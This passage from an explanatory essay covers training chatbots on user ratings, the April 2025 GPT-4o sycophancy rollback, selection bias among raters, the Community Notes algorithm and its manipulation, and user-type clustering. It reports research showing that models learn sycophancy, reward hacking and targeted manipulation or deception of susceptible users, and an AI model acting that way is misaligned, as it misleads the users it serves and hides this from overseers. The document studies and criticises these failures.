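Nie and colleagues, whose later work at Meta also tried hearts, thumbs and whether users kept chatting, concluded that models of such signals are unsuitable as direct rewards. They give four reasons:

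- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups tend to come at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score the activity instead of the answer.
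- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction more than the latest answer does.

BCO's question weights address the difference between activities but not the other three problems. Meta's character team kept the models that predict thumbs-ups and continued chatting, but only to help choose which answers to train on. The main reward came from trained annotators.

### The GPT-4o update

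OpenAI finished releasing its update on Friday, April 25, 2025. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for a chatbot's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty.

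According to the posts, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. The company may have used such data before, since the short post describes these ratings as one of its regular ways of shaping the model's behaviour. The update also changed how the model used memory (information about a user from earlier conversations) and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

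OpenAI was less certain about the cause. In what it called an early assessment, it suggested that each change may have contributed and that their combination was decisive. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Ratings had probably amplified the shift, since they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. In the short post, OpenAI was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

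Harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and three changes add 0.1, 0.08 and 0.05 to the flattering answer's score. With any one or two of these changes, the frank answer still scores higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.03 higher, so training makes it more likely.

Neither post gives the weight of the thumbs signal or reports a test of the same update without it. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about ratings than Meta's experiment, where only the weight on P[Love] differed between versions. Later accounts can sound more certain than OpenAI did. For example, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) says the company identified the signal as a contributing factor, but doesn't mention that this was an early assessment.

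### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the user trial, OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and on these measures people seemed to like it.

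The trial was unlikely to catch a problem that the same kind of feedback had helped to cause. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so in the trial too. Some experts reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because users reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

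The company then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the user trial looked good, and to give more weight to experts' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

In the short post, OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, because one default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This addresses differences in taste but not flattery, since someone who enjoys flattery might choose the most flattering personality.

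### Who leaves ratings

Both companies learned from people who chose to react, a small minority who differ from other users. Chang and colleagues give a figure of 1–3% for users who rate a chatbot's answers, but some products have lower rates. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, whose users left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

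A small sample can be accurate if it is random. Two hundred random ratings would estimate the share of satisfied users to within about 7 percentage points. But people choose whether to rate, and that choice depends partly on their opinion. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that feedback buttons attract satisfied and dissatisfied users more than neutral ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that such ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

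The size of the error depends on how much more often dissatisfied users respond. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, and suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating. Then:

share of thumbs-ups among ratings = q / (q + k × (1 − q))

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates this problem with data in which 62.5% of the true verdicts are positive and k can be as high as 10. Applying the formula to that percentage gives:

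| How much likelier dissatisfied users are to rate | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 62.5% |
| 3 times | 35.7% |
| 10 times | 14.3% |

Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce this error. With a million ratings, a company could estimate the 14.3% very precisely, but the true figure would still be 62.5%. The company also can't work out k from the ratings alone, just as nobody could tell from Federspiel's complaint logs how many uncomfortable people had stayed silent.

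Response rates also vary by topic. The paper cites differences of 10 to 1 and even 30 to 1 between groups of conversations in real products. A common correction is to estimate satisfaction separately for each topic and weight it by the topic's share of all conversations:

estimated satisfaction = Σ (topic's share of conversations × share of thumbs-ups in that topic)

Suppose writing and coding each make up half of a chatbot's conversations. Suppose also that 80% of the writers are satisfied and 1% leave a rating, while 40% of the coders are satisfied and 10% leave a rating. Pooling the ratings gives 44% thumbs-ups, because most of the ratings come from coders. Weighting the two topics equally gives the correct figure of 60%.

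The correction works only if the people who rate within each topic are typical of that topic's users. If dissatisfied coders are three times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the share of thumbs-ups in coding falls from 40% to 18%, and the corrected estimate falls to 49%. A company could instead ask a random sample of users, but some would ignore the request and others would find it annoying.

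Better sampling might not have prevented the GPT-4o problem. If most users like being flattered, even a representative set of ratings will favour flattery.

### Targeting susceptible users

A chatbot can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models with KTO on simulated users' reactions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others.

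This is possible because a chatbot's answer can depend on what a person has already written. Suppose all users give honest advice a thumbs-up 60% of the time. The 2% who are susceptible give manipulative advice a thumbs-up 95% of the time, and the rest do so 20% of the time.

| Policy | Overall share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.5% |
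| Manipulative only with susceptible users | 60.7% |

A chatbot that manipulates only susceptible users earns slightly more thumbs-ups than an honest one, though manipulating everyone would work poorly. The company would see a gain of 0.7 percentage points and might take it for a small improvement. An employee who tried the chatbot would probably see only its honest answers.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

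The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what training can produce rather than how often real products behave this way. Meta's live test can't answer that question, because Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of user. The excess goodbyes are reward hacking, but they don't show that the chatbot targeted particular users. OpenAI's posts don't include results for susceptible users either, although the company said it had learned how many people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

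*Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that people with mental illness may be especially at risk. Evaluators enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, so training on their judgments can teach a chatbot to agree with people. A user with false beliefs may then find the chatbot reassuring, talk to it more and become more convinced. The paper proposes this as a possible mechanism but does not measure how often it happens.

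### Ratings and later benefit

People who aren't especially susceptible can also give low ratings to something that helps them. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 people in the United States write two business briefs with a chatbot. For the first brief, about half used an ordinary chat window. The others also had to fill in panels about their goal, intended reader and the steps involved before the chatbot wrote a draft. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

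People who used the panels wrote better first briefs than the other group but rated the chatbot 0.34 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the work more demanding. For the second brief, they gave the chatbot clearer instructions than the other group did and again wrote better briefs. A company that kept whichever version got the higher rating would have removed the panels.

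The improvement was modest. GPT-5.4, which scored all the briefs on a scale from 1 to 4, rated the panel group 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 on the second. Human judges who read 107 of the briefs gave larger gains, of 0.44 and 0.43 points, but they saw the original formatting, which the researchers had removed for GPT-5.4. Kewenig and colleagues had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

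People who used the panels also spent longer on the first brief, about 28 minutes compared with 16 for the others. They could have noticed the benefit and still given a lower rating, reasonably judging that a slightly better brief wasn't worth another 12 minutes. But participants couldn't easily judge the benefit, since each used only one version for the first brief and had nothing to compare their brief with.

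Three days later, 65% of the people who had used the panels could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 participants answered this follow-up survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Ratings given right after a task can't measure this kind of benefit.

Two other studies of writing assistants suggest that approval and benefit are often unrelated. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote about gratitude with the help of prompts that they could mark as helpful. Among the 110 who rated at least one prompt, those who liked more of them had a better opinion of the tool, but their life satisfaction and mood did not improve significantly more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), chatbots with different personalities gave people feedback on their drafts. Writing quality improved by 0.24 points on a five-point scale with the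 most sycophantic chatbot and by 0.34 with an objective one, but there was no significant difference between the personalities after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts. Flattery didn't measurably harm people's writing, though a single session can't show its effects on larger decisions.

### Asking for more than a thumb

Companies can ask for more informative feedback, but users first have to find the form and understand it. Frik and colleagues, who worked with eBay, examined 32 AI products that collect feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Some forms were hard to find, used unclear terms or gave people little reason to fill them in. The sample left out products that don't ask for feedback and those without a free version, so it doesn't show how common feedback forms are.

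They then designed a form meant to be quick for users and detailed enough for developers, and tested it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a system learned more from comments on particular parts of it than from ratings of the whole answer, and a mixture of feedback types worked best.

Trained annotators can also give reasons. Meta has them read or take part in conversations with its role-playing characters. They may choose the more engaging of two answers, rewrite a poor one or answer questions about what went wrong. Throughout these tasks, Meta asks whether the chatbot refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock phrase. In a separate task, annotators mark answers that don't fit the character's description.

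Annotators can judge answers that ordinary users would have left unrated, which avoids part of the selection problem. But they may not want what users want, which is why Meta tried hearts. They also disagree with each other. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of answers. A reward model trained on their choices matched a randomly chosen annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, barely more than before training. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%.

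## Community Notes: finding agreement among raters who disagree

When a company pools ratings from people who disagree, the result tends to follow the largest or most active group. Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), tries to avoid this by showing a note only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

Volunteers called contributors write short notes about posts on X that they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows the notes that score well to everyone who sees the post. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the programme in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm behind the programme. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since started similar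 programmes.

### Inferring viewpoints from ratings

The algorithm has no data about contributors' politics. If Mona and Nils usually give notes the same ratings and Olga usually gives the opposite ones, the algorithm can use these ratings alone to place Mona and Nils on one side of a scale and Olga on the other, even if nobody knows what the scale represents.

The method is called matrix factorisation. Picture a table with a row for each rater, a column for each note and mostly empty cells. Matrix factorisation gives every rater and every note a few numbers that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. Recommender systems use it to predict what each user will like, whereas Community Notes uses it to find what people with different tastes agree on. The formula is:

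predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Wojcik and colleagues count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to choose "helpful".
- i_u is the leniency of rater u. It plays the role of an acceptance threshold with the sign reversed, so the model can allow for some people being stricter than others.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the viewpoint scale. If both are positive or both are negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.
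- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. This is the note's score.

The system starts with rough values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the total of the following quantity over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms are penalties that keep the numbers small unless larger ones are needed to fit the ratings. The penalty on the intercepts (μ, i_u and i_n) is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so when viewpoint and helpfulness could both explain a pattern, the model attributes most of it to viewpoint.

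In the 2022 version, a note that scores at least 0.40 is "currently rated helpful", and the public sees it. A note that scores −0.08 or below is "currently rated not helpful", and a note in between "needs more ratings".

### Two notes and two groups

Suppose earlier ratings put group A's raters at +1 on the viewpoint scale and group B's at −1. All raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.3. Everyone in group A likes the first note, and nobody in group B does. In each group, 90% like the second note. The table shows the best-fitting values of f_n and i_n.

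| Note | Raters from A and B | Share of "helpful" ratings | Viewpoint f_n | Score i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 and 50 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.17 | No |
| Second | 50 and 50 | 90% | 0 | 0.52 | Yes |
| First | 90 and 10 | 90% | 0.51 | 0.17 | No |
| Second | 90 and 10 | 90% | 0.13 | 0.43 | Yes |

With equal groups, the first note's average rating is 0.5, which is 0.2 above μ. The penalty lowers its score to 0.2 / 1.15, or 0.17. The viewpoint term accounts for the disagreement, so the model predicts ratings of about 0.96 from group A and −0.01 from group B. The second note has no gap between the groups for the viewpoint term to account for. Its average is 0.6 above μ, and its score includes nearly all of that difference.

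The second note would also win a simple vote when the groups are equal in size. But when 90 of the 100 raters come from group A, both notes get 90% approval. Both would have passed Birdwatch's original rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", but the model still separates them.

The heavier penalty matters most when only one group has rated a note. If 100 people from group A like the first note and nobody from group B has seen it, the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. The model gives the note a score of 0.11 and a viewpoint term five times as large. With equal penalties, the score would be 0.34. The second note is also delayed, because it scores only 0.10 until group B starts rating it. At least 8 of every 100 raters must come from group B for its score to reach 0.40.

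### How many ratings the system needs

The model has to estimate two numbers for every note and two for every rater. To make this possible, Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10. In the first 45 weeks, 7,544 people gave about 160,700 ratings to 15,368 notes, covering 0.14% of the possible rater-note pairs. Half the notes had four ratings or fewer. The minimums left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters, with ratings for 0.54% of the possible pairs and about six ratings for each number the model had to estimate.

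The system then fits the model a second time, using only raters with a good record. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's verdicts must match a note's eventual status at least 66% of the time, counting only ratings made before the rater could have known the result. In the Birdwatch data, this rule and similar ones for note writers removed about half of the raters and ratings. Only 5,787 notes, or 38% of those written, got a final score.

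The programme has grown much larger since then. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, analysed 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, an average of 123 ratings per note. Even so, a typical rater rated fewer than 1% of the notes.

In their version of the model, the penalty applies once per note rather than once per rating, so notes with few ratings get lower scores:

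score = sum of corrected ratings / (number of ratings + λ)

A corrected rating is what remains after subtracting the rater's leniency, the effect of viewpoint and μ. The size of the penalty is λ. If λ is 1 and every corrected rating is 0.45, a note scores 0.375 after 5 ratings and 0.43 after 20. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described another precaution in *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023). The system reran the calculation many times with invented extreme ratings added, and the low end of the note's resulting range of scores had to reach 0.32.

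Most notes never appear in public. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of notes written by a language model, 18% of the human notes and 13% of the model's notes were rated helpful. According to Community Notes documentation from March 2025, once a note reaches the required score, the system holds it for at least 30 minutes, and sometimes for up to 180 minutes, to collect more ratings. Goyal and colleagues say that notes often appear too late to stop a false claim from spreading.

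One proposed model is designed to reach decisions sooner. It estimates how closely each rater's verdicts follow the quality of notes after removing the effect of viewpoint, and gives more weight to the raters who follow it best. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as the standard model. But there is no independent measure of a note's quality, so accuracy here means closeness to what the model would conclude from many more ratings.

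### Where reasons enter

Raters can also tick reasons such as "incorrect information" or "argumentative or biased language". These tags are optional, and the main equation uses only the helpfulness ratings to infer viewpoints, leniency and scores. A "not helpful" rating therefore counts the same whether the rater objected to the sources or the tone.

The tags affect what happens around that equation in four ways:

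- **Delay.** A separate model uses tags, among other signals, to predict whether a note will soon lose its helpful status. It can hold the note back for up to 180 minutes.
- **A higher bar for inaccuracy.** If an unexpected number of raters tick "incorrect", including people who seemed unlikely to, the note needs a higher score. A strong enough signal blocks it entirely, according to Community Notes (2025).
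- **A higher bar for a shared complaint.** In the version Buterin described, a note needed 0.50 instead of 0.40 if many raters gave the same reason for finding it unhelpful.
- **Removing raters.** A second matrix factorisation uses tags to identify notes that people with different viewpoints consider abusive. A rater who called such a note helpful loses the equivalent of ten correct verdicts.

The last rule can exclude a usually accurate rater for endorsing one abusive note. Someone with 36 correct verdicts out of 40 has a record of 90%. One such endorsement lowers it to (36 − 10) / 40, or 65%, and none of their ratings count in the second round. Tags can therefore change a note's score indirectly, by changing whose ratings count. But a note whose ratings leave it below the threshold for publication can't be published, however many favourable tags it receives.

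### The Birdwatch experiments

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on Twitter users who were not contributors. Some saw a misleading tweet alone, others saw it with a note, and all said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree. Notes chosen by matrix factorisation made them 41% less likely. The share of people who found these notes helpful was also higher than for notes chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

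In a second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, the reduction was smaller, at 26%. If 40% of people would otherwise have believed a claim, a reduction of that size would lower the share to about 30%. The researchers had used the December survey to choose between algorithms, which probably made the chosen algorithm look more effective than it was. But the April survey included notes that scored too low for public display, so it may understate the effect of the notes people actually saw.

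The reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but their opinions of the notes did. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with just under half of Republicans. Agreement among contributors from different sides therefore didn't mean equal approval from Democrats and Republicans in the wider public.

Twitter also ran a live test in which it randomly showed or hid notes. Users who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. This is stronger evidence than the surveys because it records what people did, although it can't show whether they changed their minds or just didn't want to be seen sharing the post.

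### One scale and those it leaves out

The model places each rater on a single scale, but people can disagree about more than one thing. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, but it reduced the average prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one scale to avoid fitting noise in a small dataset and expected to add scales as the programme grew. Goyal and colleagues also defend a single scale, noting that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

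Later studies suggest that one division dominates. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) described each rater with 200 numbers instead of one and compared 78 million pairs. The raters in a pair tended to be either similar or dissimilar, with fewer pairs in between, as one would expect from two broad camps. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted two scales to data from June 2026 and found that a note's score, rather than its position on either scale, separated published notes from rejected ones.

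But average error is a poor test of how the model treats small groups. Suppose a note misrepresents a religious minority that makes up 10% of raters. Those raters all reject it, and everyone else likes it. If the minority is spread evenly across groups A and B, the ratings look exactly like those of the second note in the example. The model treats the minority's objection as noise, so the note scores 0.52 and is published.

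A second scale with the minority at one end and everyone else at the other would lower the score to 0.17, the same score the first note got when its raters were split 90 to 10. This note would then stay hidden. But each added scale gives another group something close to a veto, and with enough scales hardly any note would pass.

The minority can also lose all influence, because the second round ignores ratings from people who disagree with the final verdict on more than about a third of the notes that count towards their record. Goyal and colleagues' weighting could have a similar effect, since someone who consistently disagrees for reasons the scale doesn't capture may look like a poor judge of quality.

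X partly addresses this by fitting separate models to notes on particular topics and to ratings from countries where the programme is new. A topic model can find a division among raters that matters for one topic but not for others, and it is fitted without the filter on raters. It still gives each rater only one position per topic.

### Coordinated rating

The model resists organised praise much better than organised complaints. In the example, adding more "helpful" ratings from group A never gets the first note published, because the model attributes them to the raters' viewpoint. The second note starts with a score of 0.52 from equal groups, but 22 extra "not helpful" ratings from group A alone would push it below 0.40. If the extra raters had no clear viewpoint (f_u = 0), 19 would be enough.

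New raters can easily look neutral. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps a rater's position near zero until they have rated enough notes, so the model attributes more of a new rater's verdict to the note. The ten-rating minimum and the check on past verdicts make this harder to exploit, but a patient group could first build up a good record on uncontroversial notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's own code on simulated raters and found weaknesses to both bias and manipulation.

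At least one real note may have lost its helpful status because of an organized appeal. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy was rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed. Shadow of Ezra, the account that had posted the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, since notes can lose their status through ordinary disagreement. In simulated attacks on real data, Goyal and colleagues' weighting substantially reduced the damage.

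### Agreement and truth

The algorithm measures agreement, and people on both sides can agree on something false. If 90% of groups A and B share a mistaken belief about vaccines, a note that repeats it scores 0.52, just as a correct note with the same ratings would. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system guarantees accuracy. Their surveys don't establish that notes are accurate either, because a persuasive but wrong note would also have made people less likely to agree with a tweet.

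The danger is greatest where people have few ways to check a claim. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned that such a programme could publish misleading notes during elections in countries without free media and an active civil society.

The system can also fail to publish an accurate note on a divisive subject because too few raters on one side support it. Wojcik and colleagues feared that the system might work only on trivial topics, although they reported good notes on contentious political and health questions. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the researcher Renée DiResta (2026) found that her bot's notes about US elections were not always published, even when they were accurate and neutrally worded.

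### Training language models to write notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group that included Community Notes staff, proposed that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate the notes. They also suggested training the models on those ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback.

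A model trained this way would be rewarded for predicted agreement rather than predicted popularity. A reward model would estimate how different types of rater would respond to a draft note. The system would then combine these estimates into the note's expected score, i_n, and use that as the reward. A note that only one side loved would get a low reward, whereas an ordinary reward model trained on pooled ratings, such as Meta's P[Love], might score it highly if that side gave most of the ratings.

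Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well researched but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". This resembles the sycophancy in ChatGPT, except that the model would have to please both sides at once. The model could also settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest an extra reward for notes that are unusual in style or approach. They also propose letting raters write comments, which a model could use to revise a note immediately.

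X has since put the division of labour into practice. Outside developers can connect AI writers to Community Notes, and human ratings determine which of their notes appear. In X's own evaluation, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that AI writers have increased the speed and number of helpful notes and made better use of raters' time. New AI writers have to qualify first, and those with a higher success rate may submit more notes. Ratings therefore influence which AI writers can submit the most notes, even where nobody uses the ratings to retrain a model.

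The field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* had more mixed results. The language model's notes were less likely than human notes to be rated helpful, but also less likely to be rated unhelpful, and the average scores were almost equal at 0.24 and 0.25. The model's notes came late on many posts and so received fewer ratings, which lowers the chance of publication. Its success rate was still higher than that of about 85% of individual human writers, presumably because a minority of successful writers produce a large share of the human notes that pass.

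AI writers have quickly become a large part of the programme. According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write 50% of notes, and DiResta reports that X runs the six dominant AI writers. Human raters still choose among the notes, but X increasingly influences which posts get notes and what those notes contain. More notes also compete for the same raters. If the number of notes doubles and the number of ratings stays the same, each note gets half as many ratings on average.

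In early 2026, X began testing a process in which AI drafts notes on request and contributors improve them through ratings and suggestions (Social Media Today, *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*).

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for a different method, which trains on pairs of scientific papers and uses citations to indicate which one the community preferred. This method rewards overall popularity and doesn't require agreement between people who usually disagree.

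## How many ratings reveal one user's preferences

Community Notes compares people's rating records to find what they agree on. A system that tailors its answers to each user can use the same kind of record to learn how users differ, but it needs enough ratings from each person.

### Two ratings from the same person

Suppose a chatbot can explain things in style A or style B, and each style gets 50% approval. Two very different populations could produce these figures. In one, everybody accepts either style half the time, at random. In the other, half the users accept only A and half accept only B. As with the chilli soup, single ratings can't distinguish these populations, but two ratings from each person can:

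| | Everyone accepts at random | Half accept only A, half only B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 25% | 0% |
| Accept exactly one | 50% | 100% |
| Accept neither | 25% | 0% |

Ten people who rate both styles are enough to tell the populations apart. If they accepted styles at random, the chance that all ten would accept exactly one style would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Personalisation helps only in the divided population, where a chatbot that knows each user's preference gets 100% approval. In the random population, no choice of style can raise approval above 50%.

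### Recognising a user's type

Real users are less consistent. Suppose there are two equally common types of user. Type 1 accepts a certain kind of answer with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.3. The system knows these rates but doesn't know which type a new user, Pia, belongs to. After each rating, it updates the odds using Bayes' rule:

new odds of type 1 = old odds × P(rating | type 1) / P(rating | type 2)

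Each acceptance multiplies the odds that Pia is type 1 by 0.8 / 0.3, or 2.67. Starting from even odds, three acceptances in a row raise the probability to 73%, 88% and 95%. A rejection divides the odds by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5, so a rejection on the fourth answer would lower the probability to 84%. A rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance here because type 1 users rarely reject answers.

Three ratings are often not enough, because only 51% of type 1 users accept three answers in a row (0.8³). If the system collects a fixed number of ratings and then picks the more probable type, it will be right this often:

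| Ratings per user | Users sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 96% |

More types require more ratings. With eight equally common types, the system needs at least three yes-or-no ratings to identify a user's type, even if users are perfectly consistent, because each rating gives at most one bit of information.

### Choosing what to ask

The number of ratings needed also depends on which answers the system shows. The table assumes two equally common types of user. Its last column gives the average information one rating provides about the user's type.

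| Accepted by type 1 / type 2 | Acceptances in a row to reach 95% | Bits per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 1 | 0.71 |
| 80% / 30% | 3 | 0.19 |
| 80% / 70% | 22 | 0.01 |
| 80% / 80% | no number is enough | 0 |

An answer that everybody likes therefore reveals nothing about the user's type. This creates a dilemma for a system that learns while it serves people, because the most informative answer may be one that half of them dislike.

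Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are beginners. Experts accept a technical explanation 95% of the time and beginners 5%, and these rates are reversed for a simple explanation. Both groups accept a compromise 80% of the time. If the chatbot starts with the technical explanation, only 50% of new users will accept it, but their reaction identifies their type with 95% certainty. The chatbot can then choose an explanation with a 90.5% chance of acceptance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Compared with always offering the compromise, this approach loses an average of 0.3 acceptances on the first answer and gains 0.105 on each later one, so it does better only for users who ask at least four questions.

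### Clustering of bandits

So far the system has known the types in advance and only had to place Pia in one of them. *Online Clustering of Bandits* (Gentile, Li and Zappella, 2014) describes CLUB ("Cluster of Bandits"), an algorithm that discovers the groups while it makes recommendations. CLUB describes each item by a list of numbers, called features, such as how much a song resembles jazz or rock. A user's taste is a list of weights, one for each feature. The user's expected reaction to an item is the sum of the item's features, each multiplied by its weight. Users in the same group have the same taste.

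CLUB starts with a network in which every user is linked to every other, so they all form one group. It then repeats these steps:

1. A user arrives, and the system finds everyone connected to that user by a chain of links. These people are the user's current group.
2. The system pools the group's past reactions to estimate their shared taste.
3. It recommends the item with the highest expected reaction plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus makes it try items whose appeal to the group is still unclear.
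4. It uses the reaction to update a separate estimate of this user's own taste.
5. It compares that estimate with the estimates for everyone still linked to the user. If two estimates are further apart than their combined margins of error, it cuts the link.

Two sets of users become separate groups once no chain of links connects them. New users benefit from everyone's ratings at first, and from those of a more closely matched group as evidence accumulates.

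A user's margin of error depends on T, the number of times the system has served that user:

margin = α₂ × √((1 + ln(1 + T)) / (1 + T))

If the developer sets α₂ to 1, each user's margin is 0.56 after 10 ratings and 0.24 after 100. In their analysis, Gentile and colleagues give every group's list of weights a length of 1, so opposite tastes are 2 apart and unrelated tastes are 1.41 apart. If the estimates are accurate, 10 ratings from each of two users with unrelated tastes are enough to cut the link between them, because their combined margin is 1.11, which is less than 1.41. Separating two users whose tastes are only 0.3 apart takes about 300 ratings from each.

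### Groups instead of users

The main benefit of clustering is that long-run regret depends on the number of groups, m, rather than the number of users, n. For equally sized groups, Gentile and colleagues' upper limit on regret grows in proportion to m × √T, where T is now the total number of recommendations. The table compares this limit with two alternatives for 10,000 users in 10 groups, leaving out factors that depend on the features and the noise.

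| Method | Limit on regret grows with | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| A separate learner for each user | √n × √T | 100 |
| CLUB | m × √T | 10 |
| One learner per group, with the groups known in advance | √m × √T | 3.2 |

These are worst-case limits, so the differences in practice may be smaller. The full formula also includes a start-up term that grows with the number of users, because the system needs some ratings from each person before it can sort them into groups. Part of this term quadruples when the distance between the closest groups halves, although Gentile and colleagues suspect that this reflects their method of proof more than a real difficulty.

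In simulations with 500 users, CLUB always had lower regret than either a single learner for everybody or a separate learner for each user. Its lead was larger when there were fewer groups of users or when the groups were less equal in size.

The results on real data were mixed. One dataset recorded which artists 1,892 people had listened to on the music service Last.fm, and another recorded which web pages 1,861 people had saved on the bookmarking site Delicious. Each test included 50,000 recommendations, or about 27 per user. CLUB did best on Last.fm, where many people listen to the same popular artists. On Delicious, where people save very different pages, using a separate learner for each user clearly worked better. Putting people with unusual tastes into a group can therefore be worse than learning slowly from their own ratings.

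Both datasets count an item as a failure if the user never listened to it or saved it. As with Meta's heart reactions, a failure doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked the item, since many users had probably never come across it.

Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *Improved Algorithm on Online Clustering of Bandits* (2019) describes algorithms that let groups overlap or let the grouping depend on the item, so that two people can share a taste in films but not in music. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (2025) deals with fixed, limited data that a system can't add to by making new recommendations.

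*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) applies clustering to fixed sets of pairwise comparisons. The method borrows data from users who seem similar to the target user. A stricter standard of similarity excludes more people with different tastes but leaves less data to borrow. The method can then add the target user's answers to a few extra questions about the features that the existing data covers worst. When that coverage is very uneven, one such answer can be worth up to as many existing comparisons as there are features. In the experiments, the shortfall in utility after 500 rounds was 58% smaller with chosen questions than with random ones.

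### When the same signal means different things

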